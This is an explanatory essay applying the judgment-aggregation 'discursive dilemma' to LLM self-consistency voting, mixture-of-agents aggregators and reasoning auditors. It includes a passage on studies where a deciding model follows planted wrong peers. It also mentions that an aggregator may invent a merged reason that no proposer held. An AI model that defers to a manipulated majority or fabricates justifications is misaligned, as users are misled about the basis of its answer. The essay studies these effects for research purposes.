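# Conclusion-based voting in LLM ensembles and multi-agent debate

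## How a majority can accept the premises and reject the conclusion

In conclusion-based voting, the members of a group vote only on the final answer, not on the questions that lead up to it. Many systems built on large language models use this method. They put one question to several models, or to one model several times, and report the most common answer. The method is simple and often raises accuracy, but the winning answer can contradict what most of the voters think about the points on which it depends. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts long before large language models existed.

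The standard example, described in *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009), is a breach-of-contract case before three judges. The court has to decide whether the defendant had a contractual obligation not to take a certain action, and whether the defendant took it. Under legal doctrine, the defendant is liable if and only if both answers are yes. The judges see the case as follows.

| | Obligation? | Did the action? | Liable? |
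|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three judges reason correctly. Judge 2 thinks the defendant never did the act, Judge 3 thinks the contract never forbade it, and each rightly infers that there is no liability. But if the court announced all three majority findings, it would be telling the defendant that he had an obligation and broke it, but is not liable.

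The two questions about obligation and action are the *premises*, the judgments on which the answer depends. In a calculation, the premises are intermediate quantities. The *connection rule*, which every member accepts, determines the answer from the premises. Here it is the legal doctrine. The *verdict* is the final answer the group reports.

Under *premise-based voting*, the judges vote on each premise and apply the connection rule to the results, which here makes the defendant liable. Under *conclusion-based voting*, they vote only on liability, and the defendant is found not liable. A *split* is a case in which the vote on the conclusion conflicts with the answer that the majority judgments on the premises imply. The choice of method determines the outcome in a split, but Kornhauser and Sager, who brought the problem to notice in the 1980s, remark in *The Many as One* (2004) that it makes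 no difference in most cases.

Kornhauser and Sager called the problem the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit later renamed it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that needs a common position on several connected questions, whether or not legal doctrine is involved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Poisson had already pointed out a structurally similar problem in 1837, as had the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.

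### The exact condition

When the connection rule is "yes if and only if both premises hold", every consistent member belongs to one of four groups. Let *a* be the number who accept both premises, *b* the number who accept only the first, *c* the number who accept only the second, and *d* the number who accept neither, with *n* members in all. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, shows that a split occurs if and only if three inequalities hold together:

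- *a* + *b* > *n*/2 (a majority accepts the first premise)
- *a* + *c* > *n*/2 (a majority accepts the second premise)
- *a* < *n*/2 (fewer than half accept both)

The first two inequalities state that each premise wins its vote, so the connection rule gives "yes". A consistent member votes "yes" on the conclusion exactly when they accept both premises, so the conclusion gets *a* votes, and the third inequality means it loses. Leaving ties aside, if either of the first two inequalities fails, a premise loses, so the premises imply "no" and the members also vote "no" on the conclusion. If only the third fails, both premises and the conclusion win.

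In the judges' case, *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 and *d* is 0. No other distribution of three members produces this result. Each premise must have two supporters, so if nobody accepted both premises, there would have to be at least four members.

The vote totals on the premises are not enough to tell whether a split has occurred. Suppose instead that one judge rejects both premises and the other two accept both. Each premise still wins by two votes to one, but now two judges find the defendant liable, so there is no split. The result depends on how much the dissenters on one premise overlap with the dissenters on the other. Members reject the conclusion if they reject at least one premise, so a split occurs only when the two minorities together include more than half the group. In a group of 101 where 80 members accept each premise, at most 42 can reject at least one, so a split is impossible.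 If only 70 accept each premise, as many as 62 can reject at least one, so a split is possible.

With an "and" rule, this conflict can arise only when the majority votes "no" on the conclusion. A majority "yes" means that most members accept both premises, so each premise also has a majority.

Under an "or" rule, a majority can reject each premise and still accept the conclusion. In List's example, a court has jurisdiction if at least one of two grounds applies. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges reject each ground, but two of the three also hold that the court has jurisdiction. This happens when a majority rejects each premise (*c* + *d* > *n*/2 and *b* + *d* > *n*/2) but fewer than half reject both (*d* < *n*/2). It is the earlier condition with acceptance and rejection exchanged, because "at least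 one ground applies" is false exactly when the first ground fails and the second fails, which is again an "and".

### More premises, and a unanimous verdict

The conflict can be sharper with three premises. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine an employee-owned company whose employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree to give up the rise if and only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective, and the loss of pay is bearable.

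| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each premise wins by two votes to one, yet all three employees reject the conclusion. A group can therefore be unanimous about a conclusion while disagreeing about the premises. Unanimous rejection is impossible with only two majority-backed premises, because fewer than half the group rejects each one, so at least one person must accept both.

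The more premises a rule has, the less dissent on each is needed for a majority to reject the conclusion. If a rule has ten conditions and a different 6% of the members reject each one, every condition has 94% support, but 60% of the members reject the conclusion. Rules with several conditions are easy to find in software. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives the example of an agent that should recommend a fantasy film only if the user is over thirteen, has watched at least two other fantasy films, and has not expressed dislike of the books. The information on each condition may come from different sources, which may contradict one another. The probability of a split in such cases depends on how the members' judgments vary together.

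Majority voting never produces this inconsistency on one or two questions, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That member holds both winning views and is consistent, so the views cannot contradict each other. Three majorities need not have a member in common. In the contract case, Judges 1 and 2 form the majority on obligation, Judges 1 and 3 the majority on the action, and Judges 2 and 3 the majority against liability, so no judge belongs to all three. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) shows more generally that majority voting on yes-or-no questions is guaranteed to give consistent results exactly when the constraints on the answers can be written as conditions that each involve at most two questions. The contract rule cannot be written this way, because it forbids three answers together (obligation yes, action yes,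 liability no) but allows any two of them.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent member judgments, gives all members equal weight, and settles each proposition by the same rule from the votes on that proposition alone. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. Premise-based voting does not treat all propositions alike, and conclusion-based voting produces no group judgment on the premises.

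### Samples and reasoning chains

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can pick each token partly at random, so it may respond differently when asked the same question twice. Each complete response is a *sample*, and *temperature* is the setting that controls the randomness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical temperature range for this kind of voting and notes that the samples do not interact. A *reasoning chain* is the text in which the model works towards its answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced voting over such samples, gives an example in which the chain ends by multiplying 9 eggs by $2 to get $18. A program then extracts the number after the words "The answer is", and only that number enters the vote.

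Each sample can thus count as a member. In the egg problem the number of eggs and the price are the premises, and multiplication is the connection rule. A split is easy to construct. Suppose one sample has 9 eggs at $2 and answers $18, a second has 9 eggs at $4 and answers $36, and a third has 18 eggs at $2 and also answers $36. The majority holds that there are 9 eggs and that they cost $2 each, which makes $18, but the reported answer is $36. Two samples have reached the same total by different mistakes. (Nothing guarantees that the premises are the better guide in general; here the example simply makes them so.)

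The problem can also arise when a group combines numerical estimates instead of voting in the ordinary sense. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers, and its GDP, which they all agree is the product of the first two. Their median estimates of €106 thousand per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but their median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. Dietrich and List prove a new impossibility theorem that covers such problems, and they mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one place where these problems arise.

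### What a split is not

Most disagreement in a group does not involve a split. Judges can disagree on every premise and on the conclusion while the majority views remain consistent, as when one judge dissents on everything. A split also requires the members to share a connection rule, which they may not. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studies language models that judge which of two responses is better. Nineteen of the judges agreed on the responses' attributes 91.9% of the time when they chose the same winner, and still 85.9% of the time when they chose different winners. In one comparison, all 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 with stable judgments about insight found response A more insightful, but they disagreed about which was better overall. The judges share no rule for weighing insight against specificity, so the majority views on these attributes don't imply a winner that the overall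 verdict could contradict.

Sometimes the voters also disagree about the connection rule. They can then vote on it as a further proposition, but the majority judgments may again be inconsistent. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, one majority of experts expects greenhouse gases to pass a certain level by 2050, another believes that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and a third majority believes that it will not be ice-free. The three judgments cannot all be true, but this is not a split in the sense defined above, because there is no connection rule that all the experts accept.

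The same pattern is harmless when people are voting on preferences. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing a restaurant. Two of them care only about the quality of the food, and a different pair think the rib restaurant has the better food, yet two of the three want to go to the bistro, one because it is round the corner. This is formally paradoxical, but they should still go to the bistro, because each friend is the final authority on what she wants. A judgment, by contrast, is right or wrong by a standard outside the person who makes it. Arithmetic problems and questions of fact call for judgments, so when a system's answer to one conflicts with its members' premises, the conflict deserves an explanation.

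Finally, a majority can be wrong without any split. If all three judges misread the contract in the same way, their premises and verdict agree, and voting on the premises would only repeat the error. Samples from one model are prone to this because they tend to share mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that models often concentrate on a single wrong answer, which further samples then reinforce. The study measured the similarity among samples with the intra-class correlation and found values between 0.53 and 0.97. A value of 0 means that answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 means that they are identical. Conversely, when there is a split, the verdict may well be correct. A split shows only that the verdict and the majority premises cannot all be right, and other evidence is needed to tell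 which is wrong.

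## Self-consistency: voting on the final answers of sampled reasoning

*Self-consistency* is the usual name for a vote among samples from one model. Wang and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives only one response.

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took eight hand-written examples from an earlier paper.
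2. Draw *N* responses independently. They drew 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
3. Extract the final answer from each response with a short program.
4. Report the answer that occurs most often.

Self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method assumes that correct chains of reasoning, even when they take different routes, agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones do.

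Write *rᵢ* for the reasoning in sample *i* and *yᵢ* for its extracted answer. Then:

verdict = the *y* that maximises Σᵢ 1(*yᵢ* = *y*)

The term 1(*yᵢ* = *y*) equals 1 if sample *i* answered *y* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for *y*. The sum does not include the reasoning *rᵢ*, so rewriting every chain without changing its final answer would give the same result. Wang and colleagues call this "marginalizing out" the reasoning, a term from probability theory. They treat the chain as a hidden variable, and the count adds up all the chains that lead to the same answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this approach with methods that train a second model to score the reasoning itself. Self-consistency is therefore conclusion-based voting, like the judges' vote on liability.

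### Two splits among five samples

Suppose a shop refunds an item if and only if the customer returned it within 30 days and had not used it. We give a model a long complaint and sample five decisions on whether to grant the refund.

| | Returned in time? | Unused? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Samples 2 and 3 | yes | no | no |
| Samples 4 and 5 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (3 to 2) | yes (3 to 2) | no (4 to 1) |

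Each sample applies the rule correctly, but the system refuses a refund that follows from the premises most samples accept. Chains whose answer does not follow from their own steps are a separate problem.

The refusal would also look well supported. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the share of samples that agree with the verdict, and suggested using this share as a measure of confidence. Here the share is 80%, although the four samples that end in refusal are evenly split in their reasons for it.

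The same thing can happen with numbers. For example, the question might be how many items a delivery contains, where the answer is the number of boxes times the number of items per box.

| | Boxes | Items per box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Samples 2 and 3 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Samples 4 and 5 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Most common value | 4 (3 to 2) | 5 (3 to 2) | 40 (4 to 1) |

The majority values give 20, but the system reports 40. In the refund case, a sample that rejects either condition must answer "no", so samples that reject different conditions vote together. Samples with different wrong numbers vote together only if their totals happen to match, as they do here because each pair of samples doubles a different factor. The two pairs disagree on whether there are 4 or 8 boxes, so even if 40 is the true total, at most two of the four votes for it come from a correct reading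 of the question.

With three premises, as in the pay-rise case, the answer that follows from the majority value of each premise may get no votes. Suppose three samples multiply boxes, items per box and price per item as 4 × 5 × $4, 4 × 10 × $2 and 8 × 5 × $2. All three answers are $80. The majority values are 4, 5 and $2, which give $40, an answer no sample reached.

The same problem can arise with addition. If the question asked for the sum of two numbers, the readings (4, 5), (4, 10) twice and (9, 5) twice would give 14 by four votes to one, while the majority values add up to 9. In *Collective Economic Decisions and the Discursive Dilemma*, Claussen and Røisland (2005) studied groups that estimate economic quantities in this way and found that, whether the group votes or takes averages, only restrictive assumptions about how the conclusion depends on the premises rule out the dilemma.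 Averaging avoids the dilemma for sums, because the average of the totals equals the total of the averages, but not for products. In the delivery example, the average total is 36, but the average number of boxes (5.6) times the average number of items (7) is 39.2.

Drawing more samples does not help. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the vote shares as estimates of how likely the model is to give each answer. As the number of samples grows, the winning answer converges to the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the model produces the three readings of the delivery question with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. It then puts the number of boxes at 4 in 60% of samples, the items per box at 5 in 60%, and the total at 40 in 80%. A few samples might miss this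 split by chance, but a large number will almost certainly reproduce it. The probabilities also change with temperature, so a split could appear at one temperature and not at another.

### When no answer has a majority

A yes/no question with an odd number of voters always produces a majority. With more possible answers, the winner may have only a *plurality*, which is more votes than any other answer but not more than half. Suppose the five readings of the delivery question are (4, 5), (4, 10), (4, 12), (8, 5) and (9, 5). The totals are 20, 40, 48, 40 and 45, so 40 wins with two votes although the other three samples gave different totals. The majority values are still 4 and 5, which give 20, so this is a split too.

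If the 8 were a 7, the five totals would all differ, and the verdict would depend on how the system breaks ties. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, takes the tied answer that came first and reports that ties were rare. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, takes the first in alphabetical order. Under Mehta's rule, the group's answer is 20 and there is no split if the (4, 5) sample comes first, but there is a split if any other sample does.

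The premises can also lack a majority. If the samples count 4, 4, 6, 7 and 8 boxes, no count has a majority, so there is no split in the strict sense. One could use the most common value, 4, or the median, 6, but these lead to different totals. Anyone counting splits in real data has to choose a rule beforehand.

Bahuguna leaves out of the vote any response from which the program can extract no answer, about 0.5% of responses for one model and 1.4% for another. A response that reaches a conclusion on both premises but is cut off before its final answer would count in a vote on the premises but not in the vote on the answer. At these rates, the dropped responses would matter only when the vote is very close.

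### The samples must address the same premises

The verdict can split from a premise-based result only if there is such a result. In the formal set-up of *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), each agent answers yes or no to every premise on a common list, and a single function maps each combination of answers to a conclusion. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) also requires the premises to fully determine the conclusion, whatever their truth values. Reasoning chains don't come with such a list, so someone has to write one and check that each chain takes a position on every premise. How well this works depends on the question.

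It works best when the question supplies a fixed rule, as in the refund case, because the rule names the premises. Even then, a chain can stop early. If a sample concludes that the customer returned the item too late, it can refuse the refund without addressing whether the item was used. Suppose samples 4 and 5 do this. Only the other three then rule on use, and they reject "unused" by two to one. The majority premises now imply "no refund", so the split disappears even though the samples' remaining judgments are unchanged. A prompt that requires a ruling on every condition would avoid this.

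Arithmetic problems are a mixed case. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a 60-mile bike trip has one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. One chain computes 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another places the second stop at mile 45 and computes 45 − 20 = 25. The three distances given in the question can serve as premises because both chains use them, but the figure of 45 cannot because it does not appear in the first chain. The greedy response was 60 − 20 = 40, which leaves out the 15 miles. The distances it uses are correct, but it combines them wrongly, so it does not share the other chains' connection rule.

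Sometimes the chains have only the answer in common. Suppose the question is whether 1,023 is prime. One chain adds the digits, gets 6, and concludes that 3 divides the number. Another factors 1,023 as 31 × 33. Both correctly answer "no", but neither addresses the other's premise, so only the conclusion can be put to a vote. A split between the majority on the premises and the majority on the conclusion is then undefined, which is different from finding that the majority premises support the verdict.

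This limits the problem, because self-consistency is meant to find unrelated routes to one answer. Wang and colleagues compare this to how people grow more confident when several ways of thinking lead to the same result. The two chains about 1,023 support each other in this way, since both can be right. But counting final answers treats their agreement the same as that between the two pairs of samples that answered 40, even though those pairs cannot both be right about the delivery.

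### Weighted, ranked and judged votes

Researchers have proposed many refinements of self-consistency. Some examine the reasoning, but they mostly use it to decide how much a vote for an answer should count, rather than voting on each step.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, have the model rate each of its own responses. The system weights each sample *i* in proportion to exp(*cᵢ*/*T*), where *cᵢ* is its score, and reports the answer with the greatest total weight. *T* is adjustable, and a small *T* magnifies differences between scores. In the delivery example, the one sample that answered 20 would have to outweigh the other four together. If those four have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by more than *T* × ln 4, or about 1.39*T*. Even then, 20 would win because of one chain's high rating, not because most samples agreed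 on 4 boxes and 5 items. *VecCISC* (2026) selects representative chains for each distinct answer and has a separate critic model score them, but it also adds up the scores by final answer.

It is unclear how often such weights change the result of a vote. With their best method, Taubenfeld and colleagues needed ten samples to match the accuracy that plain voting reached with 18.6 on average. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven weighting methods on eight newer models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain voting. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. (Althoubi also found that wrong answers coincide more often when a model reasons at length.) Neither study examined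 premises. If weights so rarely change the result, they probably leave the outcome of most split votes unchanged, though a narrow split would be easier to overturn than a four-to-one split.

A system can also remove samples before the vote. When a problem states constraints that a program can check, one component of the system described in *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) discards candidates that violate them, then takes a majority vote among the rest. If the delivery question also said that no box holds more than six items, this check could remove samples 2 and 3. The remaining samples would still vote only on the total.

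In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) ask for several candidate answers per sample, in order of likelihood, and combine the rankings with election methods. Under instant-runoff voting, 40 wins the delivery vote in the first round, because four of the five samples rank it first. The Borda count, which gives *m* points for first place among *m* candidates and one point for last, could reverse the result. Suppose the four samples that prefer 40 all put 20 second, and the fifth puts 20 first and 40 last. With six candidates, 20 gets 26 points and 40 gets 25. The rankings contain no information about boxes or items per box, so the answer implied by the majority premises would win only because it was a popular second choice.

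Free text needs another approach, because two essays or summaries almost never match word for word. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the responses into one prompt and ask the model to choose the most consistent. The judging model can read the reasoning, so the premises can influence its choice. In one of their examples, each response gives a different list of names, and the model picks the one whose individual names recur most often in the others. Applied to the readings in the delivery example, this criterion would pick sample 1, since three samples have 4 boxes and three have 5 items per box, while every other sample has one value that only two samples share. A judge that compared totals would pick 40 instead. The instruction to choose the most consistent response doesn't specify which comparison to make.

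In mathematics, the judge seems mostly to choose the majority answer. Chen and colleagues found that its choices usually matched those of ordinary self-consistency, with nearly the same accuracy (90.2% against 90.4% on GSM8K with one model). Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, note that it sometimes rejects the majority answer for a more accurate one, and attribute this to the judging model's own reasoning. They replace the judge with a numerical measure of similarity between responses, trained to score responses with the same answer as similar. This training brings the method back towards counting answers, since it would make "4 boxes of 10" and "8 boxes of 5" score as similar because both give 40.

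*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) proposes prefix consistency, which tests how stable each chain is. The system cuts a chain off after three quarters of its length, has the model write a new ending, and gives more weight to an answer that comes up again. On one set of competition problems, the model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 87.8% of its correct answers and only 48.1% of its wrong ones. Answers from the new endings also count as votes, so an answer missing from the original samples can win. The vote again counts only final answers. The method may be less useful against wrong premises than against slips in later steps, because a chain that misreads the number of boxes will often do so near the beginning, and the new ending then builds on the mistake. Iwase and colleagues did not separate these two kinds of error.

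### Which reasoning the user sees

Plain self-consistency outputs an answer without an explanation. Showing a chain of reasoning beside the answer requires a further rule for choosing the chain, and Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency*, point out that earlier methods had no formal one. Their system scores each sample on features such as the length of its reasoning, its overlap in wording with the question, and whether its answer has come up before. It finds the answer with the highest total score, then shows the highest-scoring chain that supports it. Chen and colleagues describe standard self-consistency as using a simpler rule, which is to select the first response that gives the winning answer.

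Under both rules, the system shows only chains that end in the verdict. In a split, the user therefore always reads at least one premise that most samples reject. A chain that used every majority premise would, by the connection rule, have reached the other answer, so the system would not have shown it. The user who asks about the delivery reads either that there are 10 items in each box or that there are 8 boxes, and three of the five samples reject whichever claim appears.

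The written reasoning may not explain the model's answer. Mehta asked GPT-5.2 to answer 100 GSM8K problems with and without written reasoning, and the two answers matched 46% of the time. When they match, the model may not have needed the written steps, but the steps could still have played a part, since a model may solve an easy problem either way.

If the system shows the first chain that reached the winning answer, the order of the samples determines which reason the user sees. In the refund case, if sample 2 or 3 comes first among the four refusals, the system tells the customer that the item was used. If sample 4 or 5 comes first, it gives the late return as the reason.

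## Mixture-of-agents: when a model writes the verdict

In self-consistency, a program counts the final answers, whereas in a *mixture-of-agents* system, a language model reads the members' answers and writes the final response. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang et al., 2024) introduced the design. In its default version, six open models first answer the user's question independently. Each of the six then receives the question and all six answers, and writes a new answer. A single model, the *aggregator*, then reads the new answers and writes the response that the user sees. The members of the group are the *proposers*, the models that supply answers for others to read.

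Write *x*₁ for the question and *Aᵢ,ⱼ* for model *j* in layer *i*. The input to the next layer is then:

*xᵢ₊₁* = *S*(*Aᵢ,₁*(*xᵢ*), …, *Aᵢ,ₙ*(*xᵢ*)) + *x*₁

*S* puts the answers in a numbered list beneath a fixed instruction, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. Unlike the self-consistency formula, this formula has no term that adds up votes. The instruction is to "synthesize these responses into a single, high-quality response" and to do more than copy the given answers, with a warning that some of the information may be biased or incorrect. It contains no mention of majorities and no rule for settling conflicts. The system therefore has no fixed voting procedure, and the same pattern of proposals could lead to different verdicts on different questions.

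The aggregator also doesn't have to give the members equal weight. In an example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". The aggregator had also been one of the proposers, and its final text drew heavily on its own earlier answer. The aggregator also wrote that the song spent 12 weeks at the top of the US chart, a claim that appears in only one of the proposal excerpts. A majority rule applied sentence by sentence would have left that claim out. Later variants guide the aggregator by quality, still without counting votes. *ReM-MoA* (2026) gives it the highest-scored and lowest-scored attempts and asks it to build on the former and avoid the errors of the latter.

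Much of the method's appeal is in open-ended requests like this one, but Wang, Wang and colleagues also tried it on competition mathematics. With Llama-3-70B as aggregator, accuracy rose from 45.6% at the first layer to 58.4% at the second, and was 57.8% at the third. On questions like these, the proposals can disagree about the answer.

With several layers, the tally can depend on which layer's proposals one counts. The first-layer models answer independently, as samples do in self-consistency. The second-layer models have read the first layer's answers, much as in a round of debate, so a split in the first layer may disappear in the second, or a new one may appear. The example below avoids this problem by having only one layer of proposers.

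### Four ways to treat one split

Take the refund case again, this time with three proposers who read the same complaint.

| | Returned in time? | Unused? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | yes | yes | yes |
| Proposal B | yes | no | no |
| Proposal C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

An aggregator that has to reach a decision can treat these proposals in four ways.

| What the aggregator does | What the user reads | Split? | Open contradiction? |
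|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the majority answer | No refund | yes | no |
| Rebuilds the answer from the majority premises | In time and unused, so refund | no | no |
| Adopts one proposal | A's refund, or B's or C's refusal | only with B or C | no |
| States the majority premises beside the majority answer | In time and unused, but no refund | yes | yes |

The final text often doesn't show which of these happened. An aggregator that adopts proposal A writes the same thing as one that counts the premises and applies the rule, or one that ignores all three proposals, rereads the complaint and decides that the customer deserves a refund.

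An aggregator that repeats the majority answer may also make up a reason for it. It could write that the customer returned the item late and had used it, which merges B's reason with C's. That explanation is consistent with refusal, but no proposer held it, and each half contradicts two of the three proposers.

Only the last row of the table shows the user the conflict. A capable model would probably notice a contradiction between two short findings and a one-line decision, but it seems more likely to miss one in a long report, where the findings and the recommendation are pages apart. An aggregator can also describe the disagreement without contradicting itself, by writing that most drafts accept both conditions but most advise refusal. *MAVEN* (2026) allows for something like this by instructing the model that merges drafts to either state contradictions objectively or choose the side with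 stronger evidence.

Numerical answers can make the treatments easier to tell apart. In the earlier example with three premises, all three members calculated a price of $80, but the majority values for boxes, items and price per item implied $40. An aggregator that answers $40 has not adopted any member's answer. It may have taken the majority value for each premise, or it may have solved the problem again from the question.

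### How far a deciding model follows the majority

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup close to an aggregator, in which one model read the answers of five others, each with a one-sentence reason, and then gave the final answer. The experimenters told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong option. On one set of questions about race and ethnicity, the reasoning model o4-mini was right 98.6% of the time with two wrong peers, 66.8% with three, 54.7% with four and 27.8% with five.

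The sharp fall in accuracy comes when the wrong answer gains a majority, but the model was not simply counting votes. Once three of the five peers gave the same wrong answer, a strict vote would have been wrong every time, yet o4-mini was still right in two cases out of three. The length of an argument also mattered. With a single wrong peer among five, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on one category of questions fell from 81.4% to 71.9% when that peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. The setup may overstate the majority's influence, since the prompt told the deciding model to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents". In one case where the model had to explain its choice, it cited "the majority of the responses", although the text of the question established a different answer.

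Larger models seem to rely less on the headcount. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed models among seven peers and varied how many of them opposed a wrong answer. Models of up to 4 billion parameters went along with the wrong answer 27.8% of the time when no peer opposed it, 25.2% when two did, and 3.5% when four did and it had become the minority view. For models of 27 billion parameters or more, the rate started at 7.1% and fell with each additional opponent. A model that gives the majority's answer may still keep some trace of its own premise. In three of the four models they examined in *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) could still detect the intermediate fact behind the abandoned answer.

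The choice of aggregator also affects the result. In *Attention-MoA* (2026), the best aggregator scored 91.15% on a benchmark of open-ended requests. The worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.33%, although it did well on the same benchmark when it answered alone. Two systems with identical proposers could therefore handle the same disagreement between proposers differently.

Developers can also train an aggregator to overrule a wrong majority. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) showed a small model eight attempted solutions to a mathematics problem and rewarded it for a correct final answer. They wanted it to learn to pick out a correct minority solution and to combine sound steps from several flawed ones. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a US mathematics competition, majority voting scored 45.9%, the untrained aggregator 44.9% and the trained one 50.0%. The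 gain depended on the mix of training problems, as training only on those where the majority was wrong raised the aggregator's score to only 46.1%.

Among the methods here, combining sound steps from different attempts comes closest to rebuilding an answer from premises. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training gave the model no particular reason to prefer steps that most attempts shared over a correct step that appeared in only one of eight.

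### AgentAuditor

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that settles disagreements between agents by comparing their reasoning. It splits the reasoning of several agents, three by default, into short steps. Starting from a common root, it merges steps with similar meanings, so agents share a path until their reasoning diverges and the path forks. At each fork, a model called the auditor is given the shared steps leading up to it and the next few steps along each branch, and picks the branch it judges more reliable. The system follows that branch to the next fork and repeats the process until it reaches an answer. It can also follow several branches at once in case an early choice was wrong.

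The auditor's input includes the number of agents supporting each branch, but its instructions are to judge "process quality, not popularity". Yang and colleagues also trained it on pairs of branches, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer, and balanced the examples so that the number of supporting agents would not indicate which branch led to the right answer.

They then separated questions the majority got right from questions only a minority got right. These were the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems:

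| Method | Right when the majority is right | Right when only a minority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Model as judge of the full answers | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model that solves the problem afresh | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

The first row is true by definition. The judge almost never chose the correct answer when only a minority of agents had it, and it rejected a tenth of the correct majority answers. The model that solved the problem afresh recovered more of the correct minority answers, but it got nearly a quarter of the problems wrong that a vote would have got right. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the judge chose correct minority answers far more often (72.7%, against 81.8% for AgentAuditor). The reported AMC figure for solving afresh is 3.64%, which is so far out of line that it may be a misprint, so the GSM8K results are safer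 to rely on.

Judges do not always follow the vote so closely. On two sets of factual questions, Yang and colleagues found that a judge departed from the vote's answer on 49.2% and 45.7% of the questions where the three agents disagreed. Only 21.9% and 29.8% of those departures produced the right answer. The departure rates overstate how often the judge overruled a majority, because there is no majority when three agents give three different answers. Many of the departures also did no harm, since on the first set 83.1% of the vote's errors were on questions where no agent had the right answer.

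### Overriding a majority is not counting premises

A model can overrule a wrong majority because it spots a mistake in the majority's reasoning, solves the problem itself, or is swayed by one long, confident proposal. None of these requires the model to identify the majority view on each premise.

An example from Yang and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Six friends each eat 6 slices of cheese pizza and 4 of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need 3 of each, or 6 pizzas in total. One agent added the two kinds of slice together before converting them to pizzas. Another counted a woman named Kate as a seventh eater. The third agent got it right, but the majority vote chose a wrong answer. AgentAuditor recovered the right answer by rejecting the two faulty branches.

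But two of the three agents kept the two kinds separate, and two apparently counted six eaters, so a vote on those two points would also have led to 6 pizzas. Lumping the slices together is an error of method more than a false premise, so this case is close to a split but not a textbook example. The correct verdict fits both explanations, and we know only from the system's description that the auditor was judging the steps on their merits.

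If two agents had both counted Kate, the two explanations would predict different outcomes. The majority premise would support the wrong answer, so a system that counted premises would keep it. An auditor that checked the headcount against the question could still reject it. Choosing the correct minority answer in such a case is therefore evidence that a system is doing something other than counting premises.

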